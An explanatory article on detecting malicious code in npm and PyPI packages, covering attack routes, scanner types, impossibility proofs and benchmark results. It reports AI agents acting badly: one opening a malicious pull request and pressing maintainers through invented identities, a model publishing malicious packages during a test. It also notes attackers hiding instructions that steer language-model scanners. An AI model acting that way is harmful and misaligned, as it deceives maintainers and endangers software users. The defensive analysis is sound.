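# Scanning code for malicious content: why no detector is reliable and how layered defences raise the cost of attack

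## What malicious code is and where scanners look for it

Malicious code is code that someone deliberately puts into software to harm its users or owners. It may steal passwords or leave a hidden way into a company's computers. Much of it travels through open-source software, because programmers seldom write a whole program themselves. They download packages, which are published bundles of code, from a registry such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package that other software relies on is called a dependency, and it can have dependencies of its own. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count showing that anyone who installs the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they already trust or install.

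Scanners are programs that try to find malicious code before it does damage. Many developers are more familiar with another kind, secret scanners, which search code for leaked passwords, keys and access tokens. Secret scanning is much easier, and the reasons explain most of the difficulty of detecting malicious code.

### Secrets have a format and an issuer

The code-hosting service GitHub scans public projects for secrets by default. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for the keys of particular companies, each a regular expression (a formula that describes a string of characters). GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends that companies make their keys easy to find by including a unique prefix, highly random characters and a 32-bit checksum, a short code computed from the rest of the key. A random string that happens to start with the right prefix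 will almost never have the right checksum.

A match can then be verified, a step that has no counterpart for malicious code. If the company that issued the key has joined the partner program, GitHub sends it each match found in public code. The company can look up the key, revoke it and report whether it was real. For some types of credential, GitHub also checks whether the leaked credential still works (GitHub, 2025).

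A password can be any string, so GitHub uses an AI model to look for passwords. GitHub offers no validity check for them or for generic private keys. Even so, whether a password is valid has a definite answer, because it either opens the account or doesn't.

Now consider two short programs. One is a backup tool:

```
for each file in the user's documents folder:
    read the file
    send it to backup.example.com
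```

The other belongs to a thief:

```
for each file in the user's documents folder:
    read the file
    send it to storage.example.net
```

The two programs differ by one address, and the address alone does not show who runs the server or whether the user agreed to the copying. Swapping the addresses would not make either program look more suspicious.

Guo and colleagues distinguish capability, which is what code is able to do, from intent, which is the purpose it serves. They give the example of a JavaScript function that starts other programs. A harmless build script needs it, and so does a reverse shell, a connection through which an outsider controls the machine. A scanner can often determine capability from the code, but not always, because whether a program will ever do a given thing is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every program. Evidence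 of intent mostly has to come from elsewhere: who wrote the code, what it is described as doing, and where the data ends up.

No authority can settle whether a piece of code is malicious. The nearest substitute is a panel of experts, and experts often correct each other. Guo and colleagues built a test collection from packages that earlier datasets and security advisories had recorded as malicious. Three specialists reviewed 7,787 of these packages, and the team kept a package only if at least two specialists saw a recognisable malicious action. The team discarded 1,367 packages, more than one in six.

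### Flaws, planted flaws and lists of known ones

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and programmers usually introduce it by mistake. Only intent separates it from malicious code, just as only intent separates a backup tool from a program that steals files, and intent is hard to see in code. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) classifies an attacker's removal of a permission check as a malicious change. If a programmer removes the same check by accident, the resulting code is identical but counts as an ordinary vulnerability. An attacker who plants a flaw this way can therefore claim it was a mistake, and a scanner built to detect theft will miss it because the change itself steals nothing.

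Many tools called dependency scanners never read a package's code. They compare the names and versions of a project's dependencies with a published list, usually of known vulnerabilities but sometimes of known malware. GitHub's *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* describes a tool that checks npm dependencies against malware advisories and keeps those alerts separate from vulnerability alerts. Such lookups can raise false alarms. GitHub paused an earlier version in 2022 because it flagged private packages that shared names with public malicious ones. A larger limit is that a list contains only what somebody has already found, so it can't protect the first victim of a new malicious package.

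### The ways in

Ladisa and colleagues collected 107 ways an attacker can get malicious code into open-source software, and linked them to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. The easiest is to publish a new package under a misleading name, which doesn't require touching the real project. The name may be a likely typing error (`dajngo` for `django`), add a hyphen (`setup-tools` for `setuptools`) or include a company's name to seem trustworthy (`twilio-npm`). These packages are comparatively easy for a scanner to catch, because the whole package is new and the name is a clue.

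Taking over the account of a maintainer, someone who helps run a project and decide what goes into it, is harder but gains the attacker more. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* reports that the group deceived maintainers of three very popular npm packages, debug, chalk and axios, and then published malicious updates. Axios had over 70 million downloads a week. In the March 2026 attack on it, the attackers left the package's own program code unchanged, so a reviewer could have read every line and found nothing wrong. According to Microsoft (2026), they added one new dependency, which contained an install script, a command that can run automatically when someone installs the package.

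An outsider can also propose malicious code through a pull request, which is a request to merge changes into a project. Projects record each change as a commit, and the lines it adds and removes are its diff. The main defence here is the maintainer who reads the diff. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, discovered during tests in July 2026 that an AI agent had opened a malicious pull request on a real public project. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the institute's account, in which the agent used several invented identities to press for approval and a human maintainer refused.

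Trusted insiders are the route with the least public evidence, and Ladisa and colleagues leave them out of their taxonomy. The closest well-known case is XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in 2024 to contain a backdoor. The attacker had patiently exploited the trust and limited time of its volunteer maintainers. AWS now sees attackers publish something useful and maintain it for weeks or months before attacking its users. Identity checks don't stop such a person because the account and its permissions are genuine, so only the change itself is left to examine.

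Attackers can also target the build process, which turns source code into a released package. In July 2026 an attacker compromised four packages of the AsyncAPI project that together had over 3 million downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated pipeline to obtain the credentials of the bot account that makes its releases. Microsoft (2026) traces this to a misconfigured workflow that ran code from the attacker's pull request before anyone had merged it. Automated releases can also distribute malicious code that was added earlier, in the repository. AWS (2025) reports that an intruder with an access token committed malicious code to the repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and that the next release included it automatically. The code reached users but failed to run because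 of a syntax error.

AI coding agents, which write code and run commands on a developer's behalf, add two risks. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) distinguishes the risk that an agent may produce malicious code from the risk that it may bring in a malicious dependency. An AI model has now produced malicious code outside a laboratory. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI during a cybersecurity test. The company had wrongly left the test connected to the internet, and 15 systems installed the package.

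The installing side probably matters more often. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents ordinary-looking projects whose setup instructions pointed to the wrong package, the wrong version or an untrusted source, and asked them to install everything. Across nine combinations of model and surrounding software, the agents reliably caught crude misspellings but missed untrusted sources in almost every combination. The projects in these attacks contain a bad instruction but no malicious code, so a scanner that reads only the project's code has nothing to detect.

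### Four kinds of scanner

Which files a scanner reads matters as much as how it analyses them. On npm, install scripts run with the user's full privileges before anyone calls the package's code. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 2.2% of npm packages declare such a script. In their own collection of malicious packages, the share is 81.6%. A tool that reads JavaScript files but skips the file that lists the install commands can therefore miss many attacks. Guo and colleagues sort detectors into four types.

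Rule-based scanners use static analysis, which means they check code against human-written rules without running it. The crudest rules match words. OSSGadget, for example, flags the names of common download commands even when they occur in a comment or a README file. Better rules follow data through the program. GuardDog, from the monitoring company Datadog, checks whether information from a sensitive source flows to the network, and uses a list of known harmless install scripts to reduce false alarms. It takes about 2.5 seconds per package. However, a rule against sending private files to a server matches a legitimate backup tool as well as malware that steals files. Rules also cannot match code that is absent from the package, and AWS describes packages that download their harmful part only when they run.

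Dynamic analysis runs the code in a controlled setting called a sandbox and records which files it opens, which commands it starts, and which servers it contacts. This helps against obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does, because a disguised program still has to open a file to steal it. But the sandbox records only what happens during the run, and AWS reports malicious code that first looks for signs of a real developer's machine and does nothing if they are missing. The sandbox would also log identical uploads for the two file-copying programs.

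Machine-learning scanners learn to separate malicious packages from harmless ones using labelled examples instead of hand-written rules. The scanner first turns each package into features, such as counts of file types, the order of calls to the operating system or a graph of the program's behaviour. An algorithm then finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups of examples. It can combine many weak signs that no person would think to put in a rule. The examples limit what the scanner can tell apart, and there may be few of them. One detector, SAP, learned from 102 samples. Another machine-learning scanner, EMPHunter, needs no malicious examples. It groups the install scripts of new packages by similarity and ranks the outliers for inspection.

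Language-model scanners ask a large language model to judge whether code is malicious. SocketAI does this in three rounds and instructs the model to challenge its own earlier conclusions. IntelGuard first retrieves similar cases from a knowledge base drawn from over 8,000 threat reports, then has the model compare the code's behaviour with the package's stated purpose. Of the methods covered here, this comparison comes closest to judging intent. For example, a package described as a date formatter has no reason to upload documents. But an attacker can describe a package that steals documents as a backup tool, and AWS expects attackers to hide instructions in their packages that steer the reviewing model towards approval.

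### Counting the mistakes

Four numbers describe how well any of these scanners works. A crude rule that flags every package declaring an install script is enough to define them. GitHub, which runs npm, says that over 30,000 packages are published there each day and that hundreds of them are malicious. Suppose that exactly 30,000 packages are published in a day, that 300 of them are malicious, and that the shares with install scripts given above hold for that day: 81.6% of malicious packages and 2.2% of harmless ones.

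| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 245 | 55 | 300 |
| Harmless | 653 | 29,047 | 29,700 |
| Total | 898 | 29,102 | 30,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, here 245 of 300, or 82%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 653 of 29,700, or 2.2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 245 of 898, or 27%. The base rate is the share of all scanned items that are malicious, here 1%. Precision is low because the base rate is low. With 99 harmless packages for every malicious one, even a 2.2% false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones.

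On the test collection of Guo and colleagues, which has 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages, the same rule would flag 5,236 of the malicious ones and, at an unchanged false-positive rate of 2.2%, about 160 of the harmless ones. Recall would not change, but precision would rise to 97% because nearly half of the collection is malicious. On npm, GitHub has a person confirm each detection before it acts, and with this rule nearly three out of four of those checks would be on harmless packages.

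## What the impossibility proofs show about detection

Cohen (1987) proved in *Computer Viruses* that nobody can build a perfect scanner, one with 100% recall and no false positives on every program that anyone could write. The proof concerns viruses, which Cohen defined as programs that can alter other programs to include a copy of the virus, perhaps a modified one. Under this definition, a virus need not be harmful. One of Cohen's examples is a useful virus that asks the user's permission, compresses the programs it infects and could save over half of the space they take up. Leaving harm out makes the proof cleaner, because whether a program spreads depends on what it does, not on what its author wanted.

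### A program that contradicts its detector

Suppose that someone has written a perfect virus detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, answers "virus" or "not a virus", and is always right. D is itself a program, so anyone can put a copy of it inside another one:

```
program contrary:
    run D on the text of contrary
    if D answers "virus":
        stop
    otherwise:
        copy contrary into another program
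```

D can give only two answers. If D answers "virus", `contrary` stops and infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", `contrary` infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong. Therefore, no detector can always be right. The argument does not depend on how D works, so it applies to a list of suspicious words and to a large language model, which is also a program.

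The argument also applies to sandboxes, although 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) limits it to detectors that examine code without running it. If D runs `contrary`, then `contrary` starts another copy of D, which runs `contrary` again, and so on. Either D never finishes, or it stops the chain and gives an answer, which `contrary` then contradicts. Cohen had a separate argument for detectors that watch behaviour. A compiler, which translates source code into a form that a computer can run, may translate a new version of itself if someone gives it the right input, and by Cohen's definition it is then a virus. To predict this behaviour, a detector would have to recognise such inputs by their appearance, which is the original problem again.

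Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns (1998), in *A Framework for Modelling Trojans and Computer Virus Infection*, objected that the proof has little to do with viruses. The same contradiction appears if the infecting step is replaced with any other instruction, even one that sets a variable to zero. In their view, Cohen had proved a general fact about comparing programs and had only attached viral names to it. The names do have some basis, since Cohen's contradictory program modifies an earlier one whose infection routine his paper spells out. But the argument is general, so no detector can perfectly predict whether a program will take any given action, including uploading a password file.

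### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice had already proved the general result in his 1951 dissertation. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has that behaviour. The theorem does not apply to a program's text. A simple search can tell whether the text contains the word `upload`, but whether the program will ever upload a file is undecidable. Strictly, Rice's theorem covers the results that programs compute, but the same method of proof works for actions such as uploading.

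The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. Any supposed halting checker gives the wrong answer for a program much like `contrary`, which runs the checker on itself, then loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever".

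A perfect detector of harmful behaviour would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either. To see why, take any program P and build a new program around it:

```
program wrapped:
    run P in isolation, so that it cannot touch the user's files
    delete the user's documents
```

The computer reaches the second line, which deletes the documents, if and only if P finishes. Anyone who could find out whether `wrapped` ever deletes the documents would therefore know whether P finishes. Evans gives this argument for viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* and explains why P must be isolated. Otherwise, P might do the harm itself and then run forever, in which case the detector would correctly report harm but we would wrongly conclude that P finishes.

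Deciding whether `wrapped` deletes the documents can require settling a conjecture in number theory. Suppose P searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and finishes when it finds some. Pierre de Fermat asserted in the 1630s that there are none, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. So `wrapped` is harmless, but for more than 350 years nobody could have certified this without proving Fermat's claim. Now suppose P searches for four positive fifth powers that add up to another fifth power. Leonhard Euler conjectured that none exist, but in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, so this version of `wrapped` does delete the documents after a long search. A sensible reviewer would reject both programs without settling either conjecture, because there is no legitimate reason to delete documents after solving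 an equation.

### A virus that no detector identifies without error

Cohen showed that every detector gets some virus wrong. But `contrary` defeats only the detector inside it, so another detector could recognise it, and Cohen wrote that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, found an exception, a single virus that every detector gets wrong.

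Their virus changes its code as it spreads, so it is a family of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. Every member contains a replaceable part. The program runs that part on its own text and stops if the result is "true". Otherwise it fills the replaceable part with a random program and spreads. That part could be any program, including any detector.

For any detector written for exactly this family, there is a program that has the detector in its replaceable part. If the detector flags the program, the program stops, so it never spreads and is not an instance of any virus. If the detector passes it, the program spreads and belongs to the family. The detector is wrong in both cases, even if its author had a sample of the virus and had analysed it completely. Chess and White found that the result also holds under a looser standard, which allows the detector to confuse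 this virus with others as long as it flags no uninfected program.

They thought the practical effect was small. The detector's error may be a false alarm about a program that closely resembles a virus but doesn't spread, and no user would object to that. Commercial scanners of the time would have raised false alarms on enormous numbers of harmless programs, but none of those programs existed on anyone's computer. The theorem does rule out any promise that, for every virus, someone can write a detector with no false positives.

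### Known viruses and the time an answer takes

Many scanners try only to recognise malware that somebody has already analysed. This is easy if the malware always contains the same string, because the search needs no more steps than the combined length of the program and the string. Malware that rewrites itself has no such string. Diomidis Spinellis proved that reliably identifying such viruses is NP-complete even when their length is bounded.

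NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give such a method for every question in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether the variables in a given logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

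Spinellis turned such a formula into a virus. Each copy carries the formula, a counter and a flag that starts as false. The counter encodes one setting of the variables. When the virus reproduces, it tests the current setting, changes the flag to true if the formula comes out true, and moves the counter on by one. Once true, the flag stays true. With two variables and the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", the virus runs through all the settings in four generations:

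| Generation | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the new copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | true | true | false | true |

Suppose a detector receives the original virus and a suspect program whose counter has reached the end and whose flag is true. The suspect descends from the original only if some setting of the variables made the formula true. A detector that always answered correctly in polynomial time would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time. Deciding whether the suspect descends from the original is also in NP, because a setting that makes the formula true is a short proof of descent.

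NP-completeness does not imply that reliable identification takes exponential time, and the usual grounds for expecting it have gone. Researchers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as 2 raised to the power of a constant times n·log log n / √(log n), apart from a polynomial factor. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so the time is less than exponential, though still far more than polynomial.

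The P versus NP question, which asks whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, remains open (Computational Complexity, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, 2026). A polynomial-time detector that identifies Spinellis's viruses without error exists if and only if P equals NP.

None of this makes today's scanners faster. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Spinellis had already described a shortcut that needs no breakthrough, in which a scanner reports every program that has the virus's general form and ignores the flag and the counter. This scan takes time proportional to the program's length. It will sometimes report a program that does not descend from the virus, but users would probably tolerate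 that.

### Infinitely many errors and no error rate

Each of these proofs shows that any detector fails on at least one program. If a detector failed on only a finite number of programs, its author could add a list of corrections and make it perfect, which is impossible. So every detector fails on infinitely many programs. That doesn't give an error rate, because the detector could also be right on infinitely many programs. There are infinitely many powers of two, for example, yet hardly any whole numbers are powers of two. Evans makes the same point about the halting problem, for which a program could give the correct answer nearly all of the time. Only a test on real packages can establish how often a scanner errs on the packages that people actually publish, and the proofs give no reason to expect that rate to be high or low.

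Real computers also have finite memory, unlike the machines in Turing's proof, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. A finite computer has a finite number of possible states. If a program receives no outside input and runs for more steps than there are states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But Evans considers a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory, tiny by today's standards. It has 131,072 bits and hence 2^131072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits, so running a program for that many steps is impossible in practice.

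A scanner can answer a question about a program's behaviour if the question has a time limit. For example, it can find out whether a program uploads a file within ten minutes, on one particular machine and with particular inputs, by running the program for ten minutes and watching it, as a sandbox does. This test can miss a program that waits for a certain date to act, like one of the viruses Cohen described.

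### Rejecting what a checker cannot prove safe

A checker can avoid approving harmful programs by approving only those it can prove safe, if its users accept that it will also reject harmless programs for which it finds no proof. Rice's theorem makes some of these false rejections unavoidable, because a checker that approved every safe program and no unsafe one would be the perfect detector that the theorem rules out.

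Linux contains such a checker. The eBPF feature of Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program there could crash the whole machine, so a verifier checks each program before it runs. The verifier follows the possible paths through the program and tracks the range of values each variable could hold.

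Suppose a program takes a one-byte number from a network packet and uses it to pick an entry from a table of 64. The verifier can establish only that the number lies between 0 and 255, so it rejects the program because it might read memory beyond the table. If the programmer adds a test so that the program continues only when the number is below 64, the verifier accepts it. The verifier rejects the original program even if every packet on that network carries a number below 64, because nothing in the code proves this.

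Until 2019 the verifier rejected all loops, although most loops in ordinary programs end. It now accepts loops if it can establish that they end, but it rejects any program that would require it to examine more than a million instructions. Programmers therefore spend time rewriting correct code until the verifier accepts it. The verifier's guarantee covers memory access and running time, but not the program's purpose. Security researchers have built rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, out of eBPF code that the verifier accepts.

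Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s, requires a program's author to supply a formal proof that the code obeys a stated policy. The recipient's computer only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. It rejects any program without a valid proof, which at present would exclude practically everything on npm.

Some systems restrict sharing by tracking which users and files have influenced which others. Exact tracking takes too long, so these systems overestimate influence, and each overestimate blocks some legitimate sharing. Cohen argued that such a system moves over time towards complete isolation, where no virus can spread and nobody can use anyone else's work.

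A narrower policy would be to refuse every package that declares an install script. Few harmless packages declare one, so a registry would block few of them. The policy would stop every attack that depends on such a script, but malicious code elsewhere in a package would still run when a program first used the package.

Another way round the theorem is to block actions when a program attempts them instead of predicting them. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever send a private file, but an operating system can easily detect an attempt to send one. Evans points out that theory does not rule out a perfect monitor of this kind. It is hard, though, to define which actions to block without also stopping useful programs.

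### What the program text leaves out

A detector that could predict everything a program will do still could not tell the backup tool from the thief's program, because the code doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them. This limit does not depend on undecidability, and no amount of computation can remove it.

Thimbleby and colleagues tried to define a Trojan horse, a program that poses as another, by comparing two programs that a user cannot tell apart at first but that later behave differently. The definition applies equally in both directions, so it does not identify the impostor. They observe that a hacker could call the real login program a Trojan version of the hacker's own. To identify the impostor, someone has to know what the program is supposed to do. Even then, people may disagree about whether a program is harmful. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces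 the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware, an ad blocker that the user wanted, or something the user knowingly accepted in exchange for another service.

Some of the facts that would settle whether code is malicious don't exist yet when it is scanned. If a package downloads part of its code when it runs, the attacker can wait until after the scan to choose what the server will send.

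The program that runs may also differ from the source code that a reviewer reads. Cohen, and Thimbleby and colleagues, discuss a compiler that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. It recognises the source code of the login program and adds a backdoor while translating it. It also recognises the source code of the compiler itself and adds the same behaviour to each new version. Neither program's source code then contains anything malicious, so a reviewer who reads every line would not find the attack.

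### Attackers who can test the detector

The program `contrary` has to contain its detector and call it while running. Real attackers have a simpler method if they can obtain a scanner, or submit code to it and see the result. They can revise their code until the scanner passes it, and then publish it. Even a scanner that catches nearly all existing malware is vulnerable to this.

Cohen's example was a virus that marks every infected file by putting 1234567 on its first line. A scanner that looks for this line catches every copy. If the attacker learns of the scanner and shortens the mark to 123456, the scanner's recall falls from 100% to zero, although neither the scanner nor the damage the virus does has changed. The defender can then look for the new mark. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), an earlier version of the text, compares the situation to the saying "ain't a horse that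 can't be rode".

High recall may offer little protection here, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of the variants an attacker can produce, and its verdict on each variant is independent of the others. The attacker then needs 20 attempts on average to find a variant that passes, or 100 if the scanner catches 99%. At GuardDog's speed, 100 attempts would take just over four minutes.

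The assumption of independence favours the attacker. Variants of one program share many features, and a scanner that responds to one of these may catch every variant. Detection therefore depends heavily on which property the scanner uses. An attacker can easily change the first line of a file. Spinellis describes viruses that encrypt themselves with a new key for each copy, or that reorder and replace their own instructions, and these defeat scanners that compare code with a stored pattern. It is harder to write a program that steals files without reading them and sending them somewhere.

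Defenders can also make testing less informative. Cohen saw an advantage in using many different defences, because a virus that gets past one may fail against the next. Another proposal was to count how often programs use services that ordinary software rarely needs, and to raise an alarm above some threshold. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep the virus below it, so Cohen suggested varying the threshold to make it harder to work out. Even a known threshold slows the virus's spread, because the virus must infect other programs less often to stay below it.

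## Package scanners tested on labelled collections

The proofs don't show how often scanners err in practice. Researchers measure this by running scanners on packages that experts have already labelled as malicious or harmless. Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools, in 16 variants, on their collection of 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. Every tool received the same packages, so the results are comparable, unlike the figures that tool makers publish for their own collections. The team also examined each tool's rules and design to find out why it succeeded or failed.

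### Where the labels came from

The malicious packages came from five research datasets and from public security advisories. npm removes a malicious package once somebody reports it, so the team recovered 4,547 deleted versions from mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of the registry. Three specialists reviewed the candidates. They read only the parts that two scanners, GuardDog and OSSGadget, had flagged for touching sensitive resources, and judged the intent of the code there. All three agreed on 97.4% of the packages.

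GuardDog and OSSGadget were also among the tools under test. A malicious package that neither flagged was less likely to keep its label, which probably raises the measured recall of both. Even so, 68 packages that both tools missed stayed in the collection. GuardDog had a further advantage because one of the five datasets, the *malicious software packages dataset*, comes from its maker, Datadog. Datadog warns in the dataset's notes that GuardDog's rules found most of the contents. The dataset supplied about a tenth of the versions the team started with.

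The team used the most downloaded packages on npm for the harmless half. Somebody would probably notice malware in a widely used package quickly, so the label "harmless" is more reliable for these than for obscure ones. Popular packages are also what developers mostly install, and they are a demanding test of precision because they are larger and more varied and set off more false alarms than a random sample. But a registry scanner mostly has to judge new and obscure packages, which the test leaves out.

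### What each scanner accepts as evidence

The table shows six of the tools. The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages.

| Scanner | Evidence that leads to a flag | Recall | Precision | Harmless packages flagged (of 7,288) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj (static mode) | Any sensitive call | 98.7% | 50.4% | 6,234 |
| OSSGadget | Any suspicious word or string | 91.6% | 50.4% | 5,782 |
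| GENIE | Private data that flows to a server, under strict conditions | 46.1% | 99.8% | 7 |
| GuardDog | Data flow to the network, or a suspicious script or address | 89.9% | 97.0% | 179 |
| SocketAI | A language model's view of the code alone | 44.4% | 98.2% | 52 |
| IntelGuard | A language model's comparison with known malware | 93.8% | 98.2% | 108 |

Malicious packages make up 46.8% of the collection, so flagging everything would give 46.8% precision and perfect recall. Packj and OSSGadget do little better. In one mode, Packj flags any package that calls one of 56 JavaScript functions, such as those that can open files or contact servers. Most popular software does, so this mode flags 86% of the harmless packages. Its other mode runs the package and watches it, but this also detects capabilities that ordinary software shares with malware, and it still flags 4,656 harmless packages.

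GENIE has the opposite problem. Its rule for data theft requires at least three different pieces of information about the machine to go into the same kind of web request. Few harmless packages do this, but the rule misses a thief who takes only one or two pieces or sends the data by another channel. Gobbi and Kinder (2024) designed GENIE's rules for campaigns in which an attacker publishes many packages with the same behaviour under different names, so low recall on other attacks is unsurprising.

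Guo and colleagues attribute GuardDog's better balance to its tracing of data from a sensitive source to the network and its list of harmless install scripts. But on this collection, over 90% of its detections come from two simpler rules out of its 22, one for suspicious install scripts and one for suspicious web addresses. Even the crude install-script rule described earlier would catch 82% of the malware. GuardDog does much worse on attacks its rules were not written for, detecting 7% of the packages that build and execute new code while running and 27% of those that tamper with web pages. These figures come from an older version, since Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) announced a new rules engine in June.

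A package that does several suspicious things in sequence gives stronger evidence of intent. The tools' average detection rate was 40% for collecting information about the machine, 72% for sending data out, and 85% for packages that did both. Reading the computer's name is ambiguous, but reading it and sending it to a stranger's server is much less so. Password and key theft is still hard to detect because it uses the same functions as legitimate login libraries.

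### One model, two results

SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, yet their recall differs by 49 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the evidence each tool gives the model. SocketAI provides only the code to be judged, while IntelGuard first retrieves similar malware for comparison.

Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, describe how IntelGuard does this:

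1. It finds each call that can reach files, the network or other sensitive resources, and works backwards to collect the lines that determine what data the call receives and when it runs.
2. It summarises what this slice of code does.
3. It compares the slice with malicious examples from published threat reports, giving equal weight to the similarity of the code and the similarity of the summaries.
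4. It gives the model the closest examples, along with the analysts' reasons for calling them malicious, and asks for a verdict. One malicious slice is enough to flag the package.

The analysts' reasons matter because they record how people judged intent. In 58% of the 7,889 explanations, the analyst objected that the code did something inconsistent with the package's purpose, as when a charting library opens a reverse shell. Retrieval can also supply facts missing from the code. The package `anoularjs` contacted a web address without sending any sensitive data, and a model without retrieval classified it as harmless. IntelGuard flagged it because reports had linked the same address to an earlier campaign of packages with misspelled names.

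But retrieval probably explains little of the 49-point gap. In the IntelGuard paper's test on 1,028 malicious npm packages, IntelGuard missed 24, a model given the code without any retrieved examples missed 44, and SocketAI missed about 580. So a model can catch nearly all of these packages from the code alone, and SocketAI missed so many mainly because of its procedure. Retrieval made a much larger difference when the code was obfuscated.

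The npm benchmark identifies three flaws in that procedure. SocketAI's second round tells the model to challenge its first findings, which leads it to withdraw correct ones. The model also scores much real malware below 0.5, the threshold for flagging it. Finally, SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, so it misses malicious code deep in large packages.

Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024), who created SocketAI, reported far better results in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, with 99% precision and 95% recall using GPT-4 on 5,115 npm packages. Their workflow had the same three rounds and threshold, so these features alone do not necessarily cause low recall. However, they used a larger model and left out large packages to stay within a budget of $3,000. The code is not public, so Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from the published description,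 and they acknowledge that the commercial service may do better than their version.

IntelGuard's own score may also be inflated. Five of its eight authors also worked on the benchmark. Its knowledge base was built from reports on malicious packages listed in OSV, a public vulnerability database that also supplied many of the benchmark's packages. The IntelGuard paper excluded such overlap from its own tests, but the benchmark paper mentions no such step. The knowledge base may therefore have included reports on some of the packages in the benchmark. Any such overlap is unlikely to explain the whole score, because IntelGuard also reached 98.75% recall in a test with 959 malicious PyPI packages published after January 2025.

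### Attacks outside the program code

In 72% of the malicious packages in the npm benchmark, an install script carries out or starts the attack. Most use a `preinstall` script, which npm runs before it resolves the package's dependencies, so the attack works even if the installation later fails. In 1,362 packages (21.2%), the attack is entirely in the install script, so a tool that analyses only JavaScript cannot detect it. ProfMal, which builds a detailed graph of a program's behaviour, partly by running it, missed 1,448 packages. Guo and colleagues attribute this to attacks confined to install scripts, which leave little to put in a graph.

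A tool that does read install scripts must still distinguish malicious ones from legitimate ones. Well-known development tools such as husky and prisma also use install scripts to set themselves up. EMPHunter, which ranks install scripts by how unusual they are, was tested on finding one malicious package among 111 harmless ones. It ranked the malicious package first in 49% of trials and in the top ten in 80%. A person would therefore have to read up to ten scripts per trial to find 80% of the malicious packages.

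Scanners for PyPI packages have the same limit. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, a USENIX Security conference paper, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PyGuard, a scanner based on the mistakes of older ones. They ran four older scanners on 18,137 packages and collected the malicious code, along with the harmless code that had caused false alarms. A language model translated each piece into a sequence of actions, and an algorithm then searched for sequences that occurred only or overwhelmingly in one of the two kinds of code.

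One purely malicious sequence, called a reverse shell, opens a connection to another computer and redirects a command line's input, output and error messages through it. Renaming the variables doesn't change the sequence. PyGuard flags purely malicious sequences immediately and sends ambiguous ones to a language model, along with similar malicious and harmless examples.

PyGuard missed only 19 of the 2,363 malicious packages set aside for testing. In all 19, the malicious code was outside the Python code that PyGuard reads. It was in a dependency in eight packages, in code that the package installed from elsewhere while running in six, and in non-Python files in five.

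### How recall falls with time

Some detectors catch a much smaller share of new malware than of old. On the npm benchmark, the recall of one version of SAP, a machine-learning scanner, fell from 87% on packages from 2021 to 39% on packages from 2023. ProfMal's recall fell from 90% to 66% over the same years. Cerebro uses a small language model to classify sequences of behaviour, and its recall fell from 77% on packages from 2022 to 27% on those from 2024–25.

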